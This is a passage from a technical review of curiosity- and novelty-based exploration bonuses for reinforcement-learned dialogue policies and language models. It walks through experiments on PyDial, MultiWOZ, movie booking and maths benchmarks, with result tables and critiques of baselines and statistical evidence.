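Wesselmann adapted the module to dialogue by replacing game images with belief states. Suppose the current belief state is bₜ, the policy chooses request(pricerange), and the user's answer changes the belief state to bₜ₊₁. The module computes the bonus in four steps:

1. An encoder turns both belief states into shorter lists of numbers, called features and written φ(bₜ) and φ(bₜ₊₁).
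2. An inverse model reads the two sets of features and predicts which action came between them. Its loss, L_I, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the policy really took.
3. A forward model reads φ(bₜ) and the action, and predicts the features of the next belief state, φ̂(bₜ₊₁). Its loss is half the squared distance between prediction and outcome: L_F = ½ ‖φ̂(bₜ₊₁) − φ(bₜ₊₁)‖².
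4. The bonus is the forward loss times the bonus coefficient: (η/2) ‖φ̂(bₜ₊₁) − φ(bₜ₊₁)‖².

If there were only two features, with predicted values of 0.8 and 0.1 and actual values of 1.0 and 0.5, the squared error would be 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 and the bonus would be 0.10η.

Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the joint loss

(1 − β)L_I + βL_F.

Pathak and colleagues set β to 0.2, and Wesselmann kept that value, so the inverse loss has four times the weight of the forward loss. Without the inverse model, the encoder could give every belief state the same features, which would make the forward prediction perfect and the bonus zero everywhere. The inverse model prevents this because no network could recover the action from two identical sets of features.

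The policy learns from the sum of the task reward and the bonus. It still takes the full belief state as input, so it can choose actions using information that the encoder discards.

### What the encoder should leave out

Pathak and colleagues wanted the encoder to ignore anything that neither affects the agent nor responds to it, such as leaves moving in the wind, which would otherwise produce prediction errors indefinitely. A belief state already excludes such details because its designers included only what the dialogue needs. But it does contain the user's preferences, which the system cannot know in advance.

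After request(food), a system can learn that the user will probably name a food type, but not whether this particular user wants Indian or Turkish food. Suppose ten types are equally likely and the belief state has one number for each. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.1 for every type. When the user names one, the squared error is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, which further training cannot reduce.

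The encoder should therefore have a feature meaning "the user has given a food type", without recording which type. That feature goes from 0 to 1 whatever food the user names, so the forward model can learn to predict it and the bonus fades. The inverse model pushes the encoder towards such a feature because a rise in the probability of any food value is enough to infer that the action was request(food).

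Training pushes the encoder only weakly to discard the name. Keeping the name neither lowers nor raises the inverse loss. Only the forward loss penalises keeping it, and that loss has a fifth of the total weight. Wesselmann's largest encoder had 200 features for a belief state of 268 numbers, which left room for plenty of irrelevant detail.

Dialogue also departs from the rule for games. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to represent things that affect the agent but that it does not control, such as a vehicle someone else is driving. The user's taste in food fits that description, and a system that ignored it would recommend the wrong restaurant. The bonus can safely leave it out only because the policy receives it elsewhere.

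Some events will still be unpredictable. Wesselmann points out that a user asked about price may instead say they now want Thai food, and that the speech recogniser's confidence varies unpredictably. The system could be rewarded for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error, so that an event it can never predict earns nothing. Pathak and colleagues knew of this idea in 2017 but saw no practical way to measure the improvement. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) lists more recent methods that reward this improvement.

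The encoder may not be worth the trouble. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested curiosity without any task reward in 54 game environments. Random features were enough for many popular games, although learned features seemed to carry over better to new levels. In their booking experiments, Wang and Chen had the module predict the next dialogue state directly. The prediction error never fell to zero, so they shifted and rescaled the bonuses to an average of zero before adding them to the task reward.

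### The Cambridge experiment

Wesselmann tested the module on Cambridge restaurants with a 15 per cent semantic error rate and no action masks, the most realistic of the four environments in the thesis. The learning algorithm was ACER, and each result is an average over five random seeds. The baseline used ε-greedy exploration, with ε falling from 0.3 to zero over 4,000 dialogues. The learners with the module took no random actions, except in one experiment that combined the module with ε-greedy exploration. Wesselmann published the work with Yen-Chen Wu and Milica Gašić at ICASSP, a speech and signal processing conference, in 2019.

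Wesselmann first trained the module from scratch alongside the policy, but its losses stayed flat. An untrained forward model makes large errors for every action, so the policy was learning from bonuses that had little to do with how unfamiliar a state was.

The remedy was to pre-train the module on turns from about 1,000 recorded dialogues, after which it could keep learning together with the policy. Kamuni and colleagues also used pre-training when they built a curiosity module for MultiWOZ. They provided one version with 1,000 steps of pre-training and another that learned jointly with the policy.

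To keep the comparison fair, Wesselmann counted the 1,000 pre-training dialogues towards the total and trained the policies that used curiosity on only 3,000 more.

| Learner | Success rate, % | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | 90.8 | 8.4 |
| ACER, ε-greedy (baseline) | 92.3 | 7.2 |
| DQN, ε-greedy | 93.1 | 7.2 |
| ACER with curiosity, 77 features | 93.7 | 7.2 |
| ACER with curiosity, 200 features | 95.6 | 7.1 |

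The best version's success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than the baseline's, which cut failures by more than two fifths. Wesselmann reports that its lead over each of the three learners without curiosity was statistically significant (p < 0.002). With 77 features, the lead over ACER and DQN was not statistically significant.

The equal budget leaves out the 2,000 dialogues used to train the policy that produced the pre-training data. Those data were dialogues 2,000 to 3,000 from the training of an ordinary ACER policy in the easiest environment, with masks and without recognition errors. The module therefore started from fairly competent conversations that a new system would not have. Wesselmann argues that data from a poor policy would also work, because the module can learn what follows an action even if the action makes no sense. For future work, Wesselmann suggests pre-training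 on the first ε-greedy dialogues of a new system, which is the version a developer would need.

The number of features had a strange effect. After 4,000 dialogues of policy training, not counting pre-training, the success rates were as follows:

| Features | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| No encoder | 93.0 |
| 20 | 93.1 |
| 77 | 95.1 |
| 120 | 89.5 |
| 200 | 95.2 |

Using 120 features did worse than using either 77 or 200, for no obvious reason. The dip is bigger than the 3.3-point gain in the main comparison, so chance differences between training runs may be large enough to matter. The main comparison also used the two sizes that had already come out best. The experiment is encouraging, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

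After 1,000 dialogues, the ε-greedy baseline was ahead of the learners that explored by curiosity alone. Combining ε-greedy exploration with curiosity gave the fastest start, with 84.2 per cent success at that point, more than 5 points above the other methods. After 4,000 dialogues, however, the combination succeeded in 93 per cent of dialogues, about 2 points below curiosity alone.

### Which actions earned the bonus

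Wesselmann also recorded which actions earned the bonus in a run with masks, 15 per cent semantic errors and a module without an encoder. Asking for the area earned by far the most. Actions that gave the user information earned little because their effect on the belief state was easy to predict, and the module correctly predicted that saying goodbye would end the conversation.

Wesselmann's explanation for the area question is that price has only three possible values and users usually mention the food type before the system asks. This fits the calculation above. With three equally likely prices, the unavoidable squared error is 0.67, and it rises towards 1 as the number of values grows. Without an encoder to merge the values, the bonus probably came largely from errors in predicting which area the user would name.

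This is useful for a restaurant system, though unintended, because the system needs to ask about the area. It resembles the deliberate reward in *What does the user want?* for learning a user's wishes. But a policy also has to tell the user the name of a restaurant, and curiosity gives almost no reward for that, so the policy has to learn it from the task reward. The run used a bonus coefficient of 100, far too high for learning the task, so the amounts should not be taken as typical of a working system.

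Wesselmann also tested repeated questions by giving the trained module a request that changed the belief state, then the same request with no further change. In two examples, the bonus fell from 0.043 and 0.052 to 0.001 each. Repeating a question therefore earns little bonus unless the belief state changes again, as it would if the system newly misheard the answer.

### Four sizes of bonus

Whether the policy learned the task at all depended on the bonus coefficient. Wesselmann tested four values in the easiest environment, then retested the two smallest in the harder one. "Total reward" here includes the bonus.

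| η | Masks, no errors | No masks, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Total reward rose, no dialogue succeeded | Not tried |
| 10 | Some success, then a decline while total reward rose | Not tried |
| 1 | Success and total reward rose together | 94.2% success |
| 0.1 | Success and total reward rose together; highest success of the four | 91.8% success |
| 0 (no exploration) | High success | 90.8% success |

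At η = 100, the bonus outweighed the task reward so heavily that total reward kept rising, which on its own would have looked like healthy learning. The failure at η = 10 is easier to miss in practice because the policy learned to complete dialogues before drifting away from that behavior.

The best value was 0.1 in the easy environment and 1 in the harder one. Wesselmann concludes that a noisier environment needs a larger bonus. But the harder environment also lacked masks, which left the policy with more unsuitable actions to rule out, so either the noise or the missing masks could explain the result. In the easy environment, the masks allowed even a policy that always took its highest-rated action to do very well.

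### Adding mutual information

The forward model above outputs a single prediction, even when several different replies are likely. *Stochastic Curiosity Exploration for Dialogue Systems* (Chien and Hsu, 2020) replaces it with a probabilistic model. This model encodes belief states and actions with variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a distribution over a few numbers and learn to rebuild the input from samples of that distribution. A curiosity network takes one sample for the belief state and one for the action, and predicts a distribution for the next belief state. The bonus is the squared distance between a sample from this prediction and a sample from the encoding of the actual next belief state.

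They then add a second quantity to the bonus, the mutual information between the action and the predicted next state. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(a, s′) = E[ log ( p(a, s′) / (p(a) p(s′)) ) ].

The mutual information is 1 bit if two equally likely actions always lead to different predicted states, and 0 if the prediction is the same for both. Prediction error alone can be high because a user is erratic, whatever the system does. Adding the mutual information term favours situations in which the system's choice of action changes the predicted state.

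A computer cannot easily calculate this quantity for high-dimensional states, so Chien and Hsu train another network to estimate it. The network gives a score M to each pair of action and predicted state. Some pairs are real. Others come from shuffling a batch, so that each action ends up next to a state it did not lead to. The estimate is

(average of M over real pairs) − log(average of e^M over shuffled pairs),

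which is a lower bound on the mutual information and gets tighter as the network learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart. It is an average over a whole batch, and Chien and Hsu do not explain how they divide it among individual turns. If every turn in a batch received the same amount, the term could not favour one action over another directly.

### Eighteen tasks

Chien and Hsu tested their method on all 18 PyDial tasks, the broadest comparison of curiosity in dialogue described here. They trained DQN with 10,000 dialogues and ten random seeds for each task. Each cell gives the success rates in per cent for ε-greedy exploration, plain curiosity (Pathak and colleagues' module), and stochastic curiosity with mutual information.

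| Environment | Cambridge | San Francisco | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no errors, masks | 92.5 / 94.4 / 95.6 | 74.1 / 83.0 / 84.6 | 73.0 / 78.3 / 78.5 |
| 2: no errors, no masks | 90.7 / 95.1 / 95.1 | 90.1 / 87.4 / 92.5 | 84.9 / 79.4 / 89.4 |
| 3: 15% errors, masks | 93.6 / 94.5 / 96.1 | 73.3 / 75.9 / 82.7 | 69.0 / 69.0 / 73.8 |
| 4: 15% errors, no masks | 86.4 / 92.9 / 93.6 | 80.5 / 79.0 / 87.1 | 78.6 / 83.2 / 80.2 |
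| 5: 15% errors, masks, unfriendly user | 90.2 / 93.5 / 94.8 | 71.6 / 73.3 / 82.2 | 51.8 / 53.3 / 61.1 |
| 6: 30% errors, masks | 89.9 / 89.9 / 89.7 | 64.0 / 63.5 / 70.4 | 56.2 / 54.3 / 61.9 |

Plain curiosity beat ε-greedy exploration in 11 tasks, tied in 2 and lost in 5. The average gain was 1.6 points. Its largest gain was on San Francisco restaurants in environment 1, where it scored 83.0 per cent against 74.1. Its largest losses were in environment 2, where it scored 87.4 per cent against 90.1 on San Francisco restaurants and 79.4 against 84.9 on laptops. ε-greedy exploration had its highest scores in those domains on these two tasks, so a bonus had less room to improve them. The other three losses, on San Francisco restaurants in environment 4 and on both larger domains with 30 per cent errors, were small.

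The average gain from curiosity shrinks as the domain grows, from 2.8 points for Cambridge to 1.4 for San Francisco and 0.7 for laptops. Larger domains need more exploration, which should make curiosity more useful there, but they also give an encoder more to learn, and this may cancel out the advantage.

The stochastic version did better, with an average gain over ε-greedy exploration of 3.8 points without mutual information and 5.5 with it. The full method won 17 of the 18 tasks and lost the other by 0.2 points, and it gained most in San Francisco restaurants. VIME, the information bonus that Lipton and colleagues had tried in movie booking, gained only about 0.5 points on average in the same comparison.

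Despite these gains, the hand-written laptop policy in the PyDial benchmark still beat the full method by 8 to 24 points, depending on the environment. The gap was widest with the unfriendly user, where the bonus had brought one of its largest improvements.

The other concerns the baseline. On Cambridge restaurants in environment 4, Chien and Hsu's ε-greedy DQN reached 86.4 per cent after 10,000 dialogues. Casanueva and colleagues got 90.0 per cent from DQN on the same task after 4,000 dialogues, and Wesselmann got 93.1. Plain curiosity raised Chien and Hsu's figure to 92.9, so their DQN with the bonus did no better than Wesselmann's without it. Settings such as network size or the ε schedule can evidently matter as much as the bonus.

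The two studies also differ on pre-training. Chien and Hsu describe training the curiosity module jointly with the policy and don't mention pre-training it. They used a different learner and more than twice as many dialogues, and either difference might have given the module time to recover from a bad start.

### Curiosity in the choice of action

*Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (Niu, Ito and Nose, 2024) does not include curiosity in the reward. It builds on Deep Dyna-Q, a form of DQN that also learns a model of the user and trains on simulated conversations with it, so it needs fewer real ones. The task was movie booking, with 29 possible actions.

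Their curiosity model has no inverse model either. Niu and colleagues reason that in movie booking almost everything in the dialogue state responds to the system's actions, so there is little to filter out. The model reads the current state and a candidate action. It outputs a prediction of the next state and an estimate, c, of how wrong that prediction will be. The system can thus attach a curiosity value to every available action before taking any of them. It then chooses

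a = argmax over a′ of [Q(s, a′) + c(s, a′)].

In Wesselmann's design, the bonus becomes part of the return that the policy learns to maximise. Here the stored experience contains only the task reward, so Q still estimates task success and the bonus affects only which actions the system tries. This should make too large a bonus less harmful, at least to what Q learns. The disadvantage is that c accounts only for the next step, whereas a bonus inside the reward can also lead a policy through several familiar turns towards an unfamiliar one.

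The estimates of c are unreliable early in training, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, because the model that produces them has been trained on little data. The bonus also keeps the same weight throughout training.

The study's second idea is to schedule the user's goals by difficulty. A goal is easy if the user wants one piece of information from the system, such as the ticket itself, medium if the user wants two or three, and hard if the user wants four or five. Each of the first three training stages drew goals of a chosen difficulty, and the fourth drew from all 137 goals. Niu and colleagues compared easy-first and hard-first schedules with random order, each with and without curiosity, for six variants in all. The table lists each variant's final success rate.

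| Difficulty of goals in stages 1 to 3 | Without curiosity, % | With curiosity, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 86 | 90 |
| Easy, medium, hard | 74 | 92 |
| Easy, hard, hard | 88 | 88 |
| Easy, easy, hard | 62 | 88 |
| Hard, medium, easy | 88 | 56 |
| Hard, easy, easy | 94 | 60 |
| Hard, hard, medium | 94 | 78 |

Curiosity raised the average success rate from 75 to 89 per cent when easy goals came first, but cut it from 92 to 65 per cent when hard goals came first. The highest success rate, 94 per cent, came without curiosity. Adding curiosity to the easy-medium-hard schedule produced the shortest dialogues, which averaged 13.4 turns, compared with 18.2 for ordinary Deep Dyna-Q.

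Niu and colleagues explain the reversal by how widely the system spread its choices over the 29 actions. They measure this by entropy, which would be 4.86 bits if the system used all the actions equally often. In the first stage, easy goals without curiosity gave an entropy of 3.53, because the system mostly asked the same few questions. Curiosity raised it to 4.04. Hard goals already gave 4.17 without curiosity, so the system did not need the bonus to vary its actions. In the last stage, the hard-first learners with curiosity had still not settled on good actions. Their entropy was 4.08 to 4.42, compared with 3.57 to 3.87 for those without curiosity. Across all the conditions, final success was higher when entropy was high in the first stage and low in the last.

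The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Each success rate comes from 50 test dialogues, so the difference between 86 and 90 per cent for random order amounts to two dialogues. The hard-first collapse is too large to be explained by chance in testing, though a bad training run could still have caused it. All three hard-first schedules with curiosity have the same result after their shared first stage, 0 per cent success in 35.16 turns, which suggests that Niu and colleagues trained that stage only once. If so, one bad run might account for all three poor results.

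Niu and colleagues suggest exploring widely at first and then reducing the weight of curiosity. This agrees with the rest of their data, though they had not yet tested it.

### Curiosity since 2025

Some recent work on small dialogue policies avoids hand-designed bonuses. *An Efficient Task-Oriented Dialogue Policy* (2025) describes tailored exploration strategies as labour-intensive and instead combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search.

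*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the module to a language model that learns from human preferences, adding the forward model's error to the reward. The forward model predicts a representation of the next state, as in the original module, and the choice of representation again matters a great deal.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) sets a stricter standard for language models that act as agents. It argues that a curious agent must try varied actions and also update some model of its environment, so that its predictions improve over the course of an episode. This model can be network weights, written hypotheses or a structured memory. A booking agent that only sampled different replies would not meet this standard. It would come closer if it noted that a customer kept answering a different question from the one asked, and used that to predict the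 next answer.

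## Rewarding dialogues the system has seldom met

A prediction error can be large because the system has rarely met a situation, or because nobody could have guessed what the user would do next. A novelty bonus is meant to measure only the first cause. It rewards the system for reaching states it has seldom visited, however unpredictable the user is.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus needs only a table of visit counts. If N(s) is the number of times the system has been in state s, including the present visit, the bonus is 1/√N(s). It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) mentions 1/N(s) as an alternative, which drops to 0.25 on the fourth visit and 0.01 on the hundredth. The square root is justified statistically because the uncertainty of an average of N samples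 shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus reflects how much the system still has to learn about a state's value.

Suppose a restaurant system records only whether each of its three slots is unknown, heard or confirmed, which gives 27 possible states. After 1,000 dialogues, the bonus for the opening state, where every slot is unknown, is about 0.03. If the system has reached the state where the area is confirmed and the other two slots are unknown only three times, the bonus for a fourth visit is 0.5. With a bonus coefficient of 1 and the usual penalty of 1 per turn, that offsets half the penalty for one turn.

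Full belief states hardly ever repeat. Wesselmann's belief state contained 268 numbers, many of them probabilities that shift with the recogniser's confidence, so "cheap" at 0.95 and "cheap" at 0.94 would get separate rows in the table. The 392 binary features that Gordon-Hall and colleagues used on MultiWOZ allow about 10¹¹⁸ combinations. When every state is new, the bonus is 1 on every turn, so it doesn't steer the policy towards any particular state. It also cancels the turn penalty, which removes the incentive to finish quickly.

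Pseudo-counts try to fix this by letting similar states share their visits. A model estimates the probability ρ of the current state, trains on that state once, and estimates the probability again as ρ′. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If one more example raises the probability only from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9, so the model must already have seen many similar examples. If the probability jumps to 0.30 instead, the pseudo-count is 0.35. The method needs a good probability model of belief states, which is hard to build.

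Even accurate counts would not guarantee useful exploration. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, an agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or keep the display on. The display shows random digits and colours that carry no information about the alarm. Over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a 1/√count bonus skips the inspection, because the display supplies more observations that the agent has rarely seen.

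A dialogue policy could do something similar by asking and confirming things in odd orders, which produces new combinations of slots without revealing anything more about the user. But the proof covers policies that maximise the bonus alone, and a task reward would discourage this behaviour.

### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation replaces the table of visits with two neural networks. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change. It turns a state x into a list of numbers, f(x), which has no meaning. The second, the predictor, trains on the states the system visits and learns to produce the same numbers, f̂(x). The bonus is the squared error:

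‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

If the target's output for a state is (0.4, −1.0) and the predictor's is (−0.1, 0.2), the bonus is 0.25 + 1.44 = 1.69. After training on similar states, the predictor might output (0.3, −0.8), and the bonus would fall to 0.05.

The method relies on neural networks making smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this by training the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with one other digit in varying proportions. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

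"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, an outcome that is partly random, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find a good solution. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation removes the second because the target network always gives the same output for the same state. It also removes the third if the predictor network is at least as large as the target.

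The curiosity module must predict which food a user will name, whereas random network distillation evaluates the belief state after the user has answered. Ten food types may produce ten different states, but the predictor can learn all of them. Random network distillation offers less protection against a faulty speech recogniser, because unusual recognition errors produce unfamiliar belief states, which receive a bonus until the predictor has trained on enough of them.

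The inputs need scaling because the frozen target cannot adjust to their scale. Burda and colleagues subtract each input's running average, divide by its standard deviation and clip the result between −5 and 5. Without this scaling, the target's outputs could be nearly the same for every state.

Burda and colleagues also let the bonus continue past the end of an episode, because an agent whose future bonuses stop when a game ends has an artificial reason to avoid risky moves. They estimate two values, one for the task reward, which stops at the end of the game, and one for the bonus, which does not. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, this led agents to explore more rooms but made little difference to their average score. If bonuses stopped at the end of a conversation, a dialogue policy would similarly have a reason to delay ending it.

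Success at the game made the method famous because the game's rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent that received only the bonus found more than half of the rooms on the first level, and the best agent with both the bonus and the game's rewards often found 22 of the 24. Most of these experiments used nearly two billion frames of play, far more experience than any dialogue policy gets.

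### Uneven and fading bonuses

Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, identify several weaknesses in the bonus. It depends on the target's random weights, varies little between states, and barely changes when a state changes slightly. Over time, the predictor also learns to imitate the target on states the agent has rarely or never visited, so the bonus can disappear while much is still unexplored.

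Small changes are a particular concern in dialogue. When a user confirms a price range, only two or three of the several hundred numbers in the belief state may change, but that change determines what the system should do next.

Pecháč and colleagues respond by training the target as well. One version trains it on pairs of states to place identical states together and different ones a fixed distance apart. This makes the target harder for the predictor to imitate, so the bonus lasts longer and distinguishes similar states better. Agents trained with such methods completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. However, training the target adds a third objective to tune, alongside those of the policy and the predictor.

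*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with how the bonus is spread across states. Before training, some states earn a much larger bonus than others by chance, even though all are equally new. After long training, the bonus no longer distinguishes frequently visited states from rarely visited ones.

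Their repair uses several random targets and recovers something close to a visit count. Each time the system visits a state, the predictor trains on the output of one target picked at random. Suppose there are two targets, and for this state one outputs +1 and the other −1. The predictor's best answer is the average of the outputs it has been shown, which is like averaging coin flips. After one visit, the square of that average is 1. After n visits, its expected value is 1/n. For targets with any outputs, the estimate of 1/n is

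(f̂² − μ²) / (B₂ − μ²),

where μ is the average of the targets' outputs and B₂ is the average of their squares. The square root gives an estimate of the original count bonus, 1/√n.

The estimate is unreliable for rarely visited states. Two flips that come out +1 and −1 average to zero, as if the system had visited the state infinitely often. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second term, the ordinary squared distance between the predictor's output and μ, which works better when there have been few visits. In their test, after training, the new bonus was about half as far from the ideal 1/√n distribution as the original bonus, although both measurements varied a lot between runs. They then tested it on games and simulated robots.

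### Dialogue acts or sentences

A dialogue system can apply random network distillation to the dialogue acts or to the sentences that express them. Kamuni and colleagues tried both on MultiWOZ. For acts, the target and predictor were small networks that took as input 418 numbers encoding the exchange between user and system. For sentences, they used BERT, a language model that is trained on large amounts of text and represents sentences as lists of numbers. They trained only its last layer, because training all of BERT took far longer and gave similar results.

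BERT tends to give similar representations to sentences with similar meanings. After the predictor has trained on "I'd like somewhere cheap", its error on "I'm after an inexpensive place" should also be small, so a reworded version of a familiar request earns little intrinsic reward. A system that compared the exact words would treat the paraphrase as new.

This advantage had little chance to matter in the experiment, because the sentences came from templates and the same act would usually be worded in much the same way. BERT may also have helped by capturing similarities between domains. Asking for the area of a hotel and asking for the area of a restaurant are separate dialogue acts, but the sentences are nearly the same. After training on one, a predictor that takes sentences as input can give a smaller bonus for the other, and larger bonuses for conversations that really differ. Kamuni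 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The MultiWOZ results

Kamuni and colleagues trained policies with PPO in ConvLab-2 for one million steps and tested them on 1,000 dialogues. The task reward was 40 for success and −1 otherwise. They warmed up the distillation networks before the policy began to learn, using 100 dialogues for dialogue acts and 200 for sentences. The success rate rose from 60 per cent with plain PPO to 73 per cent with distillation on sentences.

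*Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language-based Exploration Strategies for Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, a master's dissertation at University College London by the GitHub user thenickben, gives figures for each method. The first, second and fourth columns are percentages.

| Method | Completed | Succeeded | Average turns | Booked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 72 | 60 | 19.65 | 59 |
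| Distillation, acts | 78 | 67 | 17.66 | 61 |
| Distillation, sentences | 82 | 73 | 16.80 | 68 |
| Curiosity module, acts | 74 | 64 | 17.98 | 57 |
| Curiosity module, sentences | 76 | 65 | 17.67 | 60 |
| Curiosity module trained with the policy, acts | 78 | 65 | 18.37 | 69 |

Distillation on sentences cut failures by about a third and shortened the average dialogue by nearly three turns, so the bonus did not lead the policy to prolong conversations. Both forms of distillation also had higher success rates than every form of curiosity. This is consistent with unpredictable users distorting prediction errors, but the methods also differed in settings such as learning rates and training schedules.

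With 1,000 test dialogues, random variation in testing could easily explain a one-point difference between two versions of curiosity, but not a 13-point gain. Random variation in training is harder to judge because Kamuni and colleagues do not state how many times they trained each method. They chose 1,000 dialogues after testing one trained policy 20 times at each of several sample sizes, which measures only the variation in testing.

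The bigger problem is the baseline. Kamuni and colleagues cite a success rate of 74 per cent for the PPO policy supplied with ConvLab-2, slightly better than their best result with a bonus. They changed the library's PPO settings and limited training to one million steps because of time and resources. They also removed PPO's entropy bonus, a standard term that rewards a policy for varying its choices, so that all extra exploration would come from the intrinsic rewards.

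The experiment therefore compares the novelty bonus with a baseline that has almost no incentive to explore. It doesn't test whether novelty adds anything to a well-tuned PPO that keeps its entropy bonus, which is what a developer would want to know. The 74 per cent may reflect different training conditions, so it doesn't prove that the novelty bonus is useless. But the 13-point gain is over a weak policy, and it might be much smaller over a better baseline.

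The sentences were also cleaner than real ones. Kamuni and colleagues left out language understanding, so the policy never received a misread request, and the distillation networks never scored the novelty of a garbled sentence. Both thenickben and Kamuni and colleagues report that the bonuses made policies more robust as the number of domains grew. This needs confirmation with a stronger baseline, but it would matter more than the average gain because larger domains have the most room for improvement.

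The two texts count as one experiment rather than as independent evidence. They report the same success rates of 60 and 73 per cent on the same dataset, the same gain of 10 per cent in the completion and booking rates, and the same finding about the number of domains. Their abstracts also share much of their wording. The January 2024 paper by Kamuni and colleagues does not list the dissertation among its 42 references. The dissertation's date is unclear, so either text may have come first.

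### What counts as new in generated text

"Seldom met" is harder to define for a language model that writes its own replies. Responses so rarely repeat word for word that counting whole responses would make nearly all of them look new. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem in *CDE*. They represented each maths solution as a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted how often each cell came up. Most solutions landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so nearly all of them looked familiar.

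They used the model's own surprise instead. Their bonus is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote:

−(1/T) Σ log π(token t | everything before it).

A response scores 0.11 if each of its tokens had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if each had a probability of 0.5. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by GRPO, the bonus raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent.

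This measure changes as the model learns. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) instead measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning, arguing that the target would otherwise drift towards what the model already does well.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a prediction-error bonus only to tokens that were not the model's most likely choice, since choosing the most likely token involves no exploration. On a summarisation task with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the bonus raised the share of distinct word sequences from 0.21 to 0.28 and the learned reward model's score from 0.90 to 0.95. The share had been 0.40 before reinforcement learning, so the bonus restored only part of the variety lost in training. Variety was a goal in itself in this work, which it usually isn't for a booking system.

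Prediction error also causes less trouble within a single response than in a conversation. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a model solves a maths problem, its next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so nothing random happens in between. A booking agent's next state also depends on the user's reply, which reintroduces the randomness that makes prediction error troublesome.

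Another option is an elliptical bonus, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is a vector of features describing the new response and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over earlier responses plus a small constant λ on the diagonal. If each response had its own feature, the bonus would equal 1/√(N + λ), which is almost the count bonus. When responses share features, a response scores highly if its feature vector points in a direction that earlier ones did not. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) takes the features from the model's internal states, which avoids training the extra networks that distillation would require.

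The wording of a reply is probably the wrong thing to reward in a booking agent. "Which area would you like?" and "Do you have an area in mind?" ask for the same information, while a tool call the agent has never tried may reveal a new way to complete the task. A bonus for unfamiliar combinations of tool calls and database results would be closer to the dialogue-act version of distillation. How well such a bonus would work is an open question, because the language-model studies described here used maths, database queries, summaries and general instructions.

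### Keeping the bonus away from nonsense

Nonsensical text is often very unusual. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently, particularly when the score depends on individual tokens.

Zhang and colleagues estimate visit counts with the coin-flip technique described above, using a separate copy of the language model to process each response. Their method keeps only the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest bonuses, drops isolated spikes, and removes material irrelevant to the problem, such as pointless repetition, rare characters, or program code in a task with no way to run it.

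The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six maths benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5 |
| GRPO, trained about twice as long | 41.0 |
| GRPO with the bonus | 42.2 |
| GRPO with the bonus, without removing irrelevant material | 38.9 |
| DAPO | 42.2 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 44.9 |

Without the filter for irrelevant material, the model performed worse with the bonus than with no bonus. The full method raised GRPO's accuracy at writing database queries, a task closer to what a booking agent does, from 60.7 to 63.0 per cent on familiar databases and from 74.7 to 78.0 per cent on a different benchmark.

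A stricter safeguard is to reward novelty only when the answer is correct. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* does this. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) did the same in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, and found that training became unstable when every answer could receive the bonus. However, a model that never succeeds never receives a bonus restricted to correct answers. The bonus can therefore help a model find more ways to succeed, but it can't help the model succeed for the first time, which was the problem in movie booking.

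Zhang and colleagues' method has the same limit because it caps the bonus in proportion to GRPO's learning signal, which is zero when every attempt fails.

*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) instead gives its novelty reward to incorrect answers. This makes sense for problems the model cannot yet solve, but it can also reward nonsense, which limiting the reward to correct answers would guard against. The better approach for a booking agent depends on how often it already succeeds.

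Rewarding novelty can weaken a model's other abilities, even when the novel answers are correct. Punjwani and Goldblum used random network distillation to compute a novelty bonus from the internal states of language models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. When they added the bonus directly to DAPO's reward, the answers became more varied, but maths performance fell slightly and the model did worse on tests of general knowledge. The task reward depended only on maths answers, so nothing in training corrected the decline in general knowledge. A booking agent faces a similar risk, because a reward for correct bookings does not measure whether the agent is still polite or can still explain a refund policy.

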